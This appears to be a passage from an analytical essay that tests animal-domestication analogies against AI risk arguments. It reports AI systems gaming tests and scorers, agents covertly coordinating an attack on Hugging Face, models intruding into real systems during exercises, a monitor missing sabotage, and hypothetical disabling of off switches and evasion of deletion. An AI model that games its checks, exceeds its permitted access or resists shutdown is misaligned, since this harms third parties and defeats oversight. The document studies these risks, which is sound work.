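The breeder's equation, R = h²S, predicts how much the average for a trait rises in the next generation (R) from how far the chosen parents are above the current average (S) and the trait's heritability (h²), which is the share of the variation that comes from inherited differences. Trut put h² at about 0.35 for how the foxes in the Russian domestication experiment reacted to people. If the chosen parents scored 2 points above average on a scale of tameness, their pups would score about 0.7 points above it. Breeding can therefore change temperament quickly if breeders can measure it and reject most of the candidates.

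For decades people described the fox experiment as turning a wild animal into a pet within a human lifetime. In 2020 Kathryn Lord, Elinor Karlsson and colleagues traced the founding foxes' ancestry to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century. Those farmers had selected foxes for their fur and quite possibly for being easy to handle. The experiment therefore began partway through domestication, so it is a poor guide to how fast a wild species would change. It is still good evidence that selecting for tameness works, because Trut's team also kept farm foxes that they did not select for tameness, and these did not become friendly in the same way.

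### Traits that nobody selected

Some of the tame foxes also had floppy ears, curly tails or white patches, and some bred out of season. Belyaev thought that selecting for tameness had produced these changes. Lord and colleagues doubt this for several of them. White patches, for example, were already known on the Canadian farms. In 2005 Brian Hare and colleagues reported that fox kits from the tame line followed a pointing finger about as well as puppies did, and better than kits from an unselected line, although nobody had bred them for this skill. Breeding for temperament seems to have made the foxes better at using information from people.

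Such by-products arise because one gene can affect several traits. Training a neural network can also produce by-products, because the same weights contribute to many kinds of behaviour. Developers who reward a model for pleasing its users may get flattery as well as helpfulness.

By-products can also stay hidden until conditions change. In the early nineteenth century, poor Irish families came to depend on the Lumper, a potato farmers valued for its large crops on poor soil. It was also very vulnerable to a blight that reached Ireland in 1845. Farmers grew new plants from pieces of old ones, so the whole crop was nearly identical and failed together. Nobody could have noticed the weakness from earlier harvests.

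### How many species people have domesticated

Dogs and foxes are also a biased sample, because people tend to cite the animals that domestication worked on. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond counted 148 wild land mammal species that people might have domesticated, including those that eat plants, or both plants and meat, and weigh more than about 45 kilograms on average. People had domesticated 14 of them, or 9.5 per cent.

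The count leaves out dogs because their ancestors were carnivores, and cats, rabbits and poultry because they are small or not mammals. It lists llamas and alpacas under one wild ancestor, but later genetic work traced the alpaca to a second species, the vicuña. Adding the vicuña would still leave about nine in ten of the candidates wild.

Diamond gives six reasons why a species may be unsuitable for domestication: a diet that is hard to supply, slow growth, reluctance to breed in captivity, a nasty disposition, a tendency to panic, and the wrong kind of social life. Zebras have the wrong disposition, because they become dangerous as they get older and they bite people and don't let go. Nineteenth-century enthusiasts harnessed a few to carriages, but zebras never replaced horses.

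So selection by people doesn't reliably produce tame animals, and it has worked mainly on species that were suitable to begin with. However, the 9.5 per cent figure doesn't measure the chance that people can domesticate AI, because diet, slow growth and captive breeding are no obstacle with software. A developer whose model turned out to be hard to control could also change the training and try again within months, which no horse breeder could do. Diamond's list is most relevant where it concerns disposition. Herders could see that zebras bite before relying on them, but AI developers have much less evidence about a model's disposition.

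### Domesticated animals that are dangerous

Boudry and Friederich write that "domesticated" should not be equated with "safe". People sometimes want a dangerous animal. The institute in Siberia used the same kind of selection to breed another line of foxes for aggression towards people. Boudry and Friederich cite fighting dogs and the American Bully XL, a powerful breed that can endanger even its owner. A military AI that engineers had selected for killing efficiently would also be fully domesticated, because people would control which versions survived.

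Domestication can also leave old instincts in place. Boudry points out in an essay on the website Human Progress that cattle, sheep and pigs still fight for their lives at slaughter after thousands of years of breeding. He thinks developers should aim for systems with no trace of this survival instinct. His example is a cow in a Douglas Adams novel that comes to the table and recommends its own best cuts. Developers may have an advantage over breeders because they don't have to start with an animal that wants to live, although the text they start with was written by people who do.

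### Breeding for intelligence

In 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI", systems that can reproduce, vary and undergo selection. They think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. Boudry quotes their objections and replies to them in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

Critics mainly object that breeders select animals for traits such as fur colour or milk, which don't affect whether people can control them, while developers select AI for cognitive ability, which narrows the cognitive gap that lets people stay in charge. The history of domestic animals supports this contrast. No breeder has tried to produce an animal that could outwit its owner at most things. A dog's brain is only about three-quarters the size of the brain of a wolf of similar weight, and domestic pigs and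 sheep also have smaller brains than their wild relatives.

Boudry replies that programmers have been selecting chess computers for ability for decades. The programs now far outplay every grandmaster and are no harder to control than before. This is a fair answer to the claim that ability creates a wish to dominate. It is weaker evidence about control, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board. If an agent can write software, use stolen passwords and persuade people, a mistake about its goals can do much more damage.

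Viktor Müller and his co-authors also object that nobody is in charge of the breeding. When a company publishes a model's weights, thousands of users can modify it, and some will select for models that evade filters or break into computers. Boudry answers that dog breeding worked the same way. Thousands of people with different preferences produced everything from lapdogs to sheepdogs, and such variety makes it less likely that all AI will turn out selfish. That may be right about AI as a whole, but if a single system can be dangerous, having more breeders makes it more likely that one of them will produce such a system, whether from malice or carelessness.

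### Dogs that steal when nobody can see

Breeders select animals by their visible behaviour, and dogs behave differently when they seem to think nobody can see them. Huber describes experiments in which a person forbids a dog to take food. Dogs were less hesitant to steal when the food lay in the dark, even if the person was lit. They also stole more from behind a large barrier than from behind a small one or one with a window. Given a choice between a noisy container and a silent one, they preferred the silent one, but only while the person was looking away.

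In a newer experiment, the dogs could not see the person at all during the test. A woman first forbade each dog to take food from two plates in different parts of a room. The dog could then explore, and from beside one plate, but not the other, it could see her through a gap in a curtain as she chopped carrots. Later she was absent, and a loudspeaker played either chopping or street noise. Of the 36 dogs that heard chopping, 28 went first to the plate from which they had not seen her. Only 20 of the 37 that heard street noise did so, about what one would expect by chance.

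The dogs may have worked out that she could see one of the plates from her table, or they may have followed a simpler rule of avoiding places where they had seen her. Either way, their behaviour depended on whether a person seemed likely to catch them, so a breeder who tested such dogs only while watching them would overestimate their obedience.

### Acting tame

Selection can only remove traits that the selector can detect. An AI system that understood how people were selecting it could exploit this weakness by behaving well in tests and keeping traits that its developers would have removed. Researchers call the understanding it would need situational awareness, which means a system's knowledge of what it is, how it was trained and what situation it is in. Hendrycks raises this problem, which is probably the most serious one for the hopeful argument from domestication.

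Boudry and Friederich reply that the objection threatens to be circular. A system would hide its selfishness to protect itself only if it was already selfish, so hiding can't explain where the selfishness came from. They add that for natural selection to produce the selfishness, the deception would have to continue for many generations, each slightly more selfish than the last, without developers ever responding effectively, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

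Boudry and Friederich's argument from domestication answers the claim that natural selection will make AI selfish, but it does much less to show that people can control AI. A dog that steals food in the dark wants the food and has learned when people interfere. It isn't trying to dominate anyone. Similarly, to evade control, an AI would need only an aim that its developers would object to, and ordinary training can supply one. One coding agent removed the markers used to detect its false statements in order to get a better score. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that their argument doesn't rule out catastrophes from deceptive AI in which selfishness does not build up gradually.

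The necessary awareness is no longer purely hypothetical, since developers reported signs in 2026 that some models knew when they were being evaluated.

Boudry doubts that language models deceive anyone in the full sense. He thinks they continue a story, so a model given a story about a treacherous AI will write treacherous lines, just as it will write declarations of love in a romance. He adds in *What Does AI Want?* that a deceptive moth benefits because its genes spread, whereas a deployed model has nothing at stake. This is a reasonable warning against reading human motives into a model's words. It is less reassuring about agents that act, because a false invoice can cost a bank money whether or not the sender had anything at stake.

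He also points out that when companies find deceptive behaviour, they retrain the model, so deception is bad for the model's prospects. But companies can only retrain against deception they find. If some versions misbehave openly and others only when unobserved, developers will remove the openly misbehaving ones first.

### Failures too rare for tests to find

Testing has limits even if a model isn't hiding anything. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people will have to judge complex AI by its outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. By a standard statistical rule, if a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the testers can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less often than about 3 ÷ n. After 10,000 clean tests, it might still fail three times in every 10,000 uses, or 300 times a day if people used it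 a million times a day.

Boudry agrees that selecting by outward behaviour is risky, but replies that breeders did so for thousands of years without knowing genetics. Developers are better off than breeders in some ways, because they can run the same model through millions of invented situations and examine some of its internal activity. But a breeder's mistakes usually appeared one litter at a time, while a popular model can be in use around the world within days of its release.

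### Goals that need no evolved drive

Zador and LeCun assume that an AI without an evolved survival instinct has no reason to resist people. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that many different goals would give a system the same reasons to stay in operation, gain resources and keep its options open, because these are useful for almost any goal. This argument is called instrumental convergence, and Stuart Russell summed it up as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead."

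Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, and it always succeeds if nobody interferes. There is a 5 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Disabling its off switch first would raise its chance of success from 95 to 100 per cent. A robot that chose purely by the chance of success would disable the switch, even though it has no wish to live and no evolutionary history.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2021 for idealised agents. In a simple case, an agent can accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose from n others. If each outcome has a random value, all are equally likely to be the best. Staying on is therefore the better choice for a fraction n ÷ (n + 1) of possible goals, or 90 per cent when n is nine.

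Real developers don't assign goals at random, and trained systems don't choose perfectly. A developer could also reward a robot for stopping when somebody asks it to. Omohundro allowed for this, since he expected a strong drive towards self-preservation in AIs "unless they are explicitly constructed otherwise". It is hard to be sure that this has worked, and that again depends on how well people can test the system.

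Boudry and Friederich leave instrumental convergence outside the scope of their paper. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry writes that instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. He argues elsewhere that an animal's goals are lasting drives tied to a sense of self, while a computer's are narrow targets that depend on context. Without a request, a language model would do nothing.

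That describes a chatbot better than it describes an agent that has been given a week's work and treats a locked file or a missing permission as an obstacle to get around. Such an agent could interfere with its own shutdown without having a sense of self, if it predicted that the shutdown would stop it from finishing and gave finishing more weight than its instructions to allow a shutdown. It might avoid the interruption and still never try to take over the world. Instrumental convergence shows that a system without evolved drives could resist control, but it doesn't show how often trained systems will.

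### What it would mean for AI to go feral

A feral AI would be a system that copies itself onto computers its developer doesn't control, without any person deciding which copies survive. A system that broke out of a sandbox, or whose weights were published, would not be feral as long as people still chose which versions to run. If the copies also varied, natural selection would act on them. Copies that hid well, obtained computing power and avoided deletion would leave more descendants than copies that shut down when asked.

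This has happened on a small scale in a sealed environment. In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated world in which short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites that nobody had designed soon appeared. They had lost part of their own copying code and used their neighbours' instead. Other programs then evolved resistance to them.

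A runaway AI would start with the traits its developers had trained into it. Feral dogs don't turn back into wolves, and likewise a runaway copy of an obedient model might well go on obeying people for a while. But obedience would then put the copies at a disadvantage, because people would be telling them to stop.

Attempts to delete AI copies could make those that evade deletion dominant sooner, as antibiotics do with resistant bacteria. Suppose there are a million copies, of which 100 can evade deletion, and each clean-up removes 99 per cent of the rest. Even without new copying, the evaders would rise from 0.01 per cent of the population to about 1 per cent after one clean-up, 50 per cent after two and 99 per cent after three.

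Viktor Müller and his colleagues think this danger is close. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which models did so without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They accept that this is not yet evolution. Boudry stresses that even self-editing systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine still have to pass tests that people set, but he finds it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, either by accident or because somebody releases it on purpose.

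He doesn't expect this to end the world. Computer viruses and antivirus programs have competed for decades without either winning for good, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He acknowledges an exception in the large animals that our ancestors drove to extinction, but replies that mammoths had no clever allies, whereas people would have domesticated AI to hunt down the feral kind. This defense would work only if the domesticated AI is as tame as it seems.

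Even so, the two sides largely agree about what to prevent. Boudry and Friederich are optimistic because people do the selecting, which would no longer be true of AI that reproduced by itself. They write that superintelligent AI competing in this way could pose "a grave danger to human societies", and Boudry supports his critics' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators would also need a measurable way to tell when a system has become capable of evolving. People often notice that an animal population has gone feral only after it has started to spread.

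## Whether the animal comparison improves estimates of danger

Software that copied itself and hid from people could do a lot of damage without being especially clever. People who conclude from the cat comparison that AI is harmless tend to overlook such dangers, because they judge how dangerous a system is by how intelligent it is. LeCun has never set out the reasoning step by step, but his public remarks suggest something like this:

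1. Only a system with general intelligence beyond ours could cause a catastrophe.
2. Developers can't build such a system without first giving machines the abilities of an animal such as a cat.
3. Current AI lacks those abilities.
4. So a catastrophe is not near.

According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, Yann LeCun said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that an AI takeover was science fiction and that current AI was not smart enough to control humanity. He also said that a superhuman machine can't suddenly appear and dominate people, because AI develops gradually in many fields.

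The argument depends on the claim that progress will be gradual. Even if AI is below a cat's level, a catastrophe could be near if developers could get from that level to beyond human level in a year or two. Nobody knows how long that would take, but the best score on ARC-AGI-3 went from almost nothing to almost perfect in six months.

### Harm without intelligence

More intelligent animals do not always kill more people. Mosquitoes spread the malaria that kills about 600,000 people a year, while tigers kill perhaps a hundred. Smallpox, which is caused by a virus with no brain, killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century.

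As smallpox shows, a catastrophe in the sense of very many deaths doesn't require superior intelligence. The virus kills by multiplying inside people's bodies, which a language model can't do. But a model that knew enough biology could help somebody make a pathogen even if it couldn't steer a robot across a room, because that person would have the motive and do the physical work.

Less dramatic harms may also come early. In *Understanding Cognition-Induced Risks in Agentic AI Systems*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sort risks by three levels of mental ability: reasoning about objects and data, dealing with other agents, and representing one's own states. At the lowest level, which they call "physical cognition", they already list people losing the habit of thinking for themselves, machines displacing workers, and models seeking resources they were not meant to have. They hold that current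 models have reached this level, but their evidence is mostly written exams in subjects such as science and medicine. A cat would fail these exams, and passing them doesn't show that a model understands the physical world in LeCun's sense.

The claim that catastrophe requires superior intelligence is more plausible for a permanent loss of human control than for mass deaths, which a virus can cause. To take control and keep it, a system would have to outdo the people trying to regain control, though not at everything. People keep elephants in captivity, although elephants are much stronger and have a far better sense of smell, because people are better at the skills that matter for captivity, such as planning and making chains.

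### Research mathematics before a cat's abilities

AI systems did original mathematics in 2026 before they could match a cat, so machines don't have to gain abilities in the order that a ranking of animals would suggest. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing liquids and gases. In October it released results on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63 per cent of these were full solutions and another 27 per cent settled special cases. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost between $100 and $1,000.

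On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-readable mathematics. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers, which accepted every step. djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that the big news in mid-2025 had been that AI matched the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

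Meanwhile, leading models still make visual mistakes that people rarely make. The ladder is therefore a poor guide to the order in which AI acquires abilities. LeCun seems to have changed his view slightly on this. In the summer he attributed AI's success at mathematics and code to patterns in its training data, but in Seoul he made those two fields exceptions to his claim that AI only replays what humans already know.

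It is less clear what the mathematics implies about danger. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware after somebody asks it to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, called the real proof "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams also considers the opposite possibility, that the kind of intelligence needed for the proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

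The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he expected people who understood the new ideas to find uses for some of them (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). The proofs alone are weak evidence that AI could overpower anyone. But it matters that AI's large lead is in mathematics and programming, because people use those skills to improve AI and to attack computers. Learning to climb as well as a cat would help much less with either.

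### Dependence on people for power and chips

The cat argument is stronger if it rests on AI's dependence on people rather than on a ranking of intelligence. An AI that can't act skilfully in the physical world, or keep learning from what happens there, would still need people to run the power stations, make its chips and replace the broken ones. If it killed everyone, it would soon stop working.

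Computers on this scale also break down often. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 chips in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Software handled nearly all the restarts without much help from staff, but it couldn't replace a burnt-out part. Robots can tidy a kitchen slowly, but they are a long way from being able to run a chip factory.

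This defence works best against the fear that an AI will soon decide to exterminate people. It assumes that the AI would look ahead and recognise that it needed them. A reckless system might not, and a person using AI to make a pathogen might not care. Forecasters therefore have a reason to lower their estimate of the chance of deliberate extermination in the next few years, but hardly any reason to lower their estimate of the chance that AI helps to cause a deadly epidemic.

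An AI could also depend on people without being under their control. A house cat can't open a tin, yet its owner feeds it every day. Dictators depend on farmers and electricians and still rule them. An AI that needed more chips could buy them, persuade someone that they were a good investment, or hide what it was using them for. People may also come to depend on the AI, and a hospital that used it to run its wards would hesitate to switch it off.

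The weakness in learning offers even less protection, because agents can keep notes and developers train new models every few months. Better robots would remove part of the physical dependence. LeCun's own company is trying to build systems that understand the physical world, and if he succeeds, the best reason for calm will weaken.

### The break-ins of 2026

AI agents harmed outsiders in 2026 without any of the cat's physical abilities. In July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

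Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. They looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and most of the attack seems to have been aimed at learning how the scorer worked. The agents expected the scorer to check for cheating, but as far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set up that check.

Anthropic reported four incidents in September in which its Claude models got into real outside systems during security exercises. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Each run involved a single copy of a model working for between 10 and 34 hours. The company first described the cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that everything was simulated. After a closer look, it concluded that they had tended to explain away evidence that the systems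 were real and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. One model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it usually carried on when researchers reran it from earlier points.

LeCun told Forlini that such incidents are "totally preventable" and that many AI companies don't understand cybersecurity. He has a good case about prevention, since Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. His claim that OpenAI's agents did exactly what people asked is harder to accept, because according to METR, agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

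These cases show that an AI with very uneven abilities can break into a stranger's computers and continue for hours, and that many agents together can do things none of them could do alone. They are much weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe. The agents were mostly trying to pass a test, and Anthropic found no sign in its four cases of goals beyond the assigned task or of attempts to evade oversight. In the OpenAI case, activity declined as the agents' runs ended, whereas an agent trying to take control would have had reason to keep itself running.

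Cotra, who was one of METR's investigators, took a darker view in a personal essay. She felt that the July attack was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expected that within another six months, leading agents could probably keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. In her scenario, the AI's dependence on people doesn't stop it, because they haven't noticed the operation and keep supplying chips and building better models. Her "halfway" is a judgement, and no one has a scale to check it against. METR's picture of the incident is also incomplete, because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI, lacked some of the agents' messages, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

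### How forecasts based on animals turned out

People have used animals to forecast AI's progress for decades, so we can check some of the dates they predicted. In a well-known set of forecasts from the late 1990s, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected general-purpose robots to reach the level of a lizard, then a mouse, a monkey and a human, at ten-year intervals.

| Level | Moravec's date | What had happened by then, or by late 2026 |
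|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 2010 | Robots vacuumed floors, but no household robot did a range of chores |
| Mouse | 2020 | GPT-3 wrote fluent text, but no robot learned its way around as well as a mouse |
| Monkey | 2030 | Some robots can tidy unfamiliar rooms, slowly and with mistakes |
| Human | 2040 | AI solves famous problems in mathematics, but has nothing like a person's skill with objects |

Moravec based the dates on computing power. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to do the work of the human retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he put the figure for a whole person at 100 trillion. A single H100 chip can do roughly ten times that many simple operations a second. The hardware therefore arrived early, but the animal robots came late or not at all. Reasoning, which Moravec expected only at the human level, advanced faster than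 all the abilities he expected to come first. This is odd, because years earlier he had described Moravec's paradox, that reasoning is easier to program than perception and movement.

Cotra made a more careful attempt in 2020. As the blogger Scott Alexander explains in *Biological Anchors*, the foundation Open Philanthropy had asked her when human-level AI would arrive. She estimated how much computing it would take to train "transformative" AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and then estimated when somebody could afford that much computing. The "anchors" for her estimate were amounts of computing taken from biology.

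One of Cotra's anchors was a human childhood and youth. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, it performs 10^24 over a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Another anchor was evolution since the first animals with neurons, for which she estimated 10^41 operations. If the largest training runs grew tenfold every two years, they would take 34 years to get from the lower figure to the higher one. Because the biological comparison left such a wide range, Cotra had to decide how much weight to give each anchor. She gave most of the weight to estimates in between, which were based on how much training a model of about the brain's size would need. Her median date was 2050.

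In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander judged that the report had predicted the AI boom and that its assumptions had mostly held up better than its critics' objections. But he thought a date in the 2050s was no longer plausible. He put most current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and Cotra had moved her own to 2040 by 2022.

Much of the error probably came from a part of the calculation unrelated to animals. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for language models had halved about every eight months. Over six years, training becomes about 5 times as efficient if the computing needed halves every two and a half years, and 512 times as efficient if it halves every eight months.

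Cotra also supported her method by pointing out that image-recognition models used about as much computing as a bee's brain and recognized images about as well. Eleni Shor, an intern at Open Philanthropy who posted under the name guicost, checked this against a 2004 experiment. Bees flew into a maze, saw a picture of a flower, plant stem or landscape, and had to choose a picture of the same kind from four others. They chose correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

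Image models did about as well as bees on a similar task with roughly a thousandth of the computing. When Shor put that ratio into Cotra's calculation, the median date moved from 2050 to 2035. Shor thought the comparison too weak to justify such a large change and suggested 2045. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI safety, objected that a bee also uses its brain to fly, find its way and judge distances, while the model only sorts pictures. A bee may also land on the wrong picture because it wants to do something else. Shah guessed that AI would need about a twentieth of the human brain's computing, not a thousandth, and also arrived at about 2045.

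The choice of task can change such a ratio greatly. Shor notes that people use a few quadrillion times as much computing as a desktop machine to add two numbers, a ratio that doesn't help estimate when AI will transform the economy. She picked a task that involved learning from a few examples because that ability seemed more relevant and also, she admitted, because scientists had tested both bees and machines on it.

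Later evidence has supported earlier dates, so the comparison with bees seems to have moved Cotra's forecast in the right direction, though one success could be luck. Forecasts that didn't use animals have also gone badly wrong. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Skilled forecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of 2026.

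### Why a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever?

Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in 2024 that people should mostly stop using analogies to argue about AI risk. He had collected examples, including ones about octopuses, aliens and a sorcerer's apprentice. In another, Cotra repeated a comparison with raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but could tear off its owner's face when it grows up. Barnett asked why she had chosen a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever, which he considered just as valid.

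Barnett accepted that a chimpanzee can illustrate how a carefully raised creature might turn on the people who raised it, but he argued that it can't show that AI is likely to do the same. The comparison gives listeners a vivid picture of how AI will behave without giving them a reason to expect that behaviour. He wanted people to argue from how AI systems actually work. He expected companies to build AIs from human writing, inspect them and select the ones that people trusted, and he expected progress to come in small steps.

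One critic replied that the golden retriever was the more selective choice, since people have domesticated so few species. Barnett answered that developers select AI systems for good behaviour, and nobody has bred chimpanzees that way. Each animal resembles AI in some respects, and the dispute is about which of these resemblances matter.

Another critic argued that Barnett was using analogies too. Barnett had called his own picture a "straightforward" extrapolation of current trends, but extending a trend assumes that the next few years will resemble the last few. Without a worked-out model of what drives the trend, this is also reasoning by resemblance, and a comparison with chimpanzees is at least explicit.

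Extending a trend has an advantage over comparing AI to animals because it gives a number that can turn out wrong. Cotra's January forecast of time horizons was wrong within two months, and everyone could see by how much. It is hard to say what AI would have to do in the next two months to prove the chimpanzee comparison wrong.

### When a comparison can carry weight

Probability theory gives a way to work out how far a piece of evidence should move an estimate:

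odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if AI is dangerous ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not)

Suppose someone starts with a 10 per cent chance that AI will take control, the lower end of Hinton's estimate, which is odds of 1 to 9. Pointing to a frightening animal should leave that estimate at 10 per cent, because people could find one just as easily if AI were safe. Now suppose researchers find that a model breaks rules when it seems to be unobserved, and that dangerous models are three times as likely to do this as safe ones. The odds become 3 to 9, or 25 per cent. In practice nobody knows how much more likely a piece of evidence is if AI is dangerous, but it helps to ask whether it is about equally likely either way.

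An animal comparison can improve an estimate of AI danger if the cause of the animal's behaviour is also present in the AI. Breeders and AI developers can only select for traits they can detect, so the warning from dogs that steal food in the dark applies fairly well to AI. A tiger is dangerous to its owner largely because its ancestors lived by killing large animals. A language model has no such ancestors, so Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub can only illustrate his worry.

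It also helps to count all the relevant cases, as Diamond did with large mammals, instead of picking the one that suits the argument. Even then, the count may measure the wrong thing, because many of the species couldn't be domesticated for reasons that don't apply to software. A comparison is more useful if it leads to a prediction that researchers can test. For example, if models are like the dogs in the curtain experiment, they should break more rules when they have signs that nobody is watching.

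### Testing particular routes to harm

AI developers and outside testers already try to measure danger by assessing separately each way a model could cause harm. They ask whether it could break into a defended network, copy itself onto other computers, deceive the people overseeing it or help a novice make a biological weapon. To test for help with weapons, for example, they can give one group of novices the model and another only the internet, then compare how well the groups do on harmless stand-in tasks.

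Separate tests of dangerous abilities suit a model with uneven abilities much better than a single comparison with a cat. A model might fail to help novices but be very good at breaking into networks, and its developer could use the separate results to decide which safeguard to strengthen. A single rating of "below a cat" would not distinguish between the two abilities.

But testers can only check for dangers they have thought of. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not shown that its models could behave as badly as they did in the break-ins. It had never run a security exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and could not be solved within the permitted limits, but it built one afterwards. In that exercise, Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the worst of the incidents, took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, and two newer models did so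 in about 30 per cent. The newer models took such action only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their result is a doubtful guide to what they would do in a real system.

Monitoring has similar gaps. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage and recklessness. It would have missed the worst incident, because the model repeatedly stated that nothing was real and the monitor also treated this as true.

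Testing one agent would also not have revealed what 1,200 could do together. Tests of sudden disasters don't pick up slow changes either, such as the link that Wang and colleagues report between heavy chatbot use and loneliness. Finding out whether one causes the other would take studies of users over months or years.

Testers also need to know why a model misbehaved before they can tell whether a fix will last. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of future incidents to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned changes would address the cause. Anthropic found no single root cause for its models' biased reasoning, although extra alignment training made it less common on a separate test.
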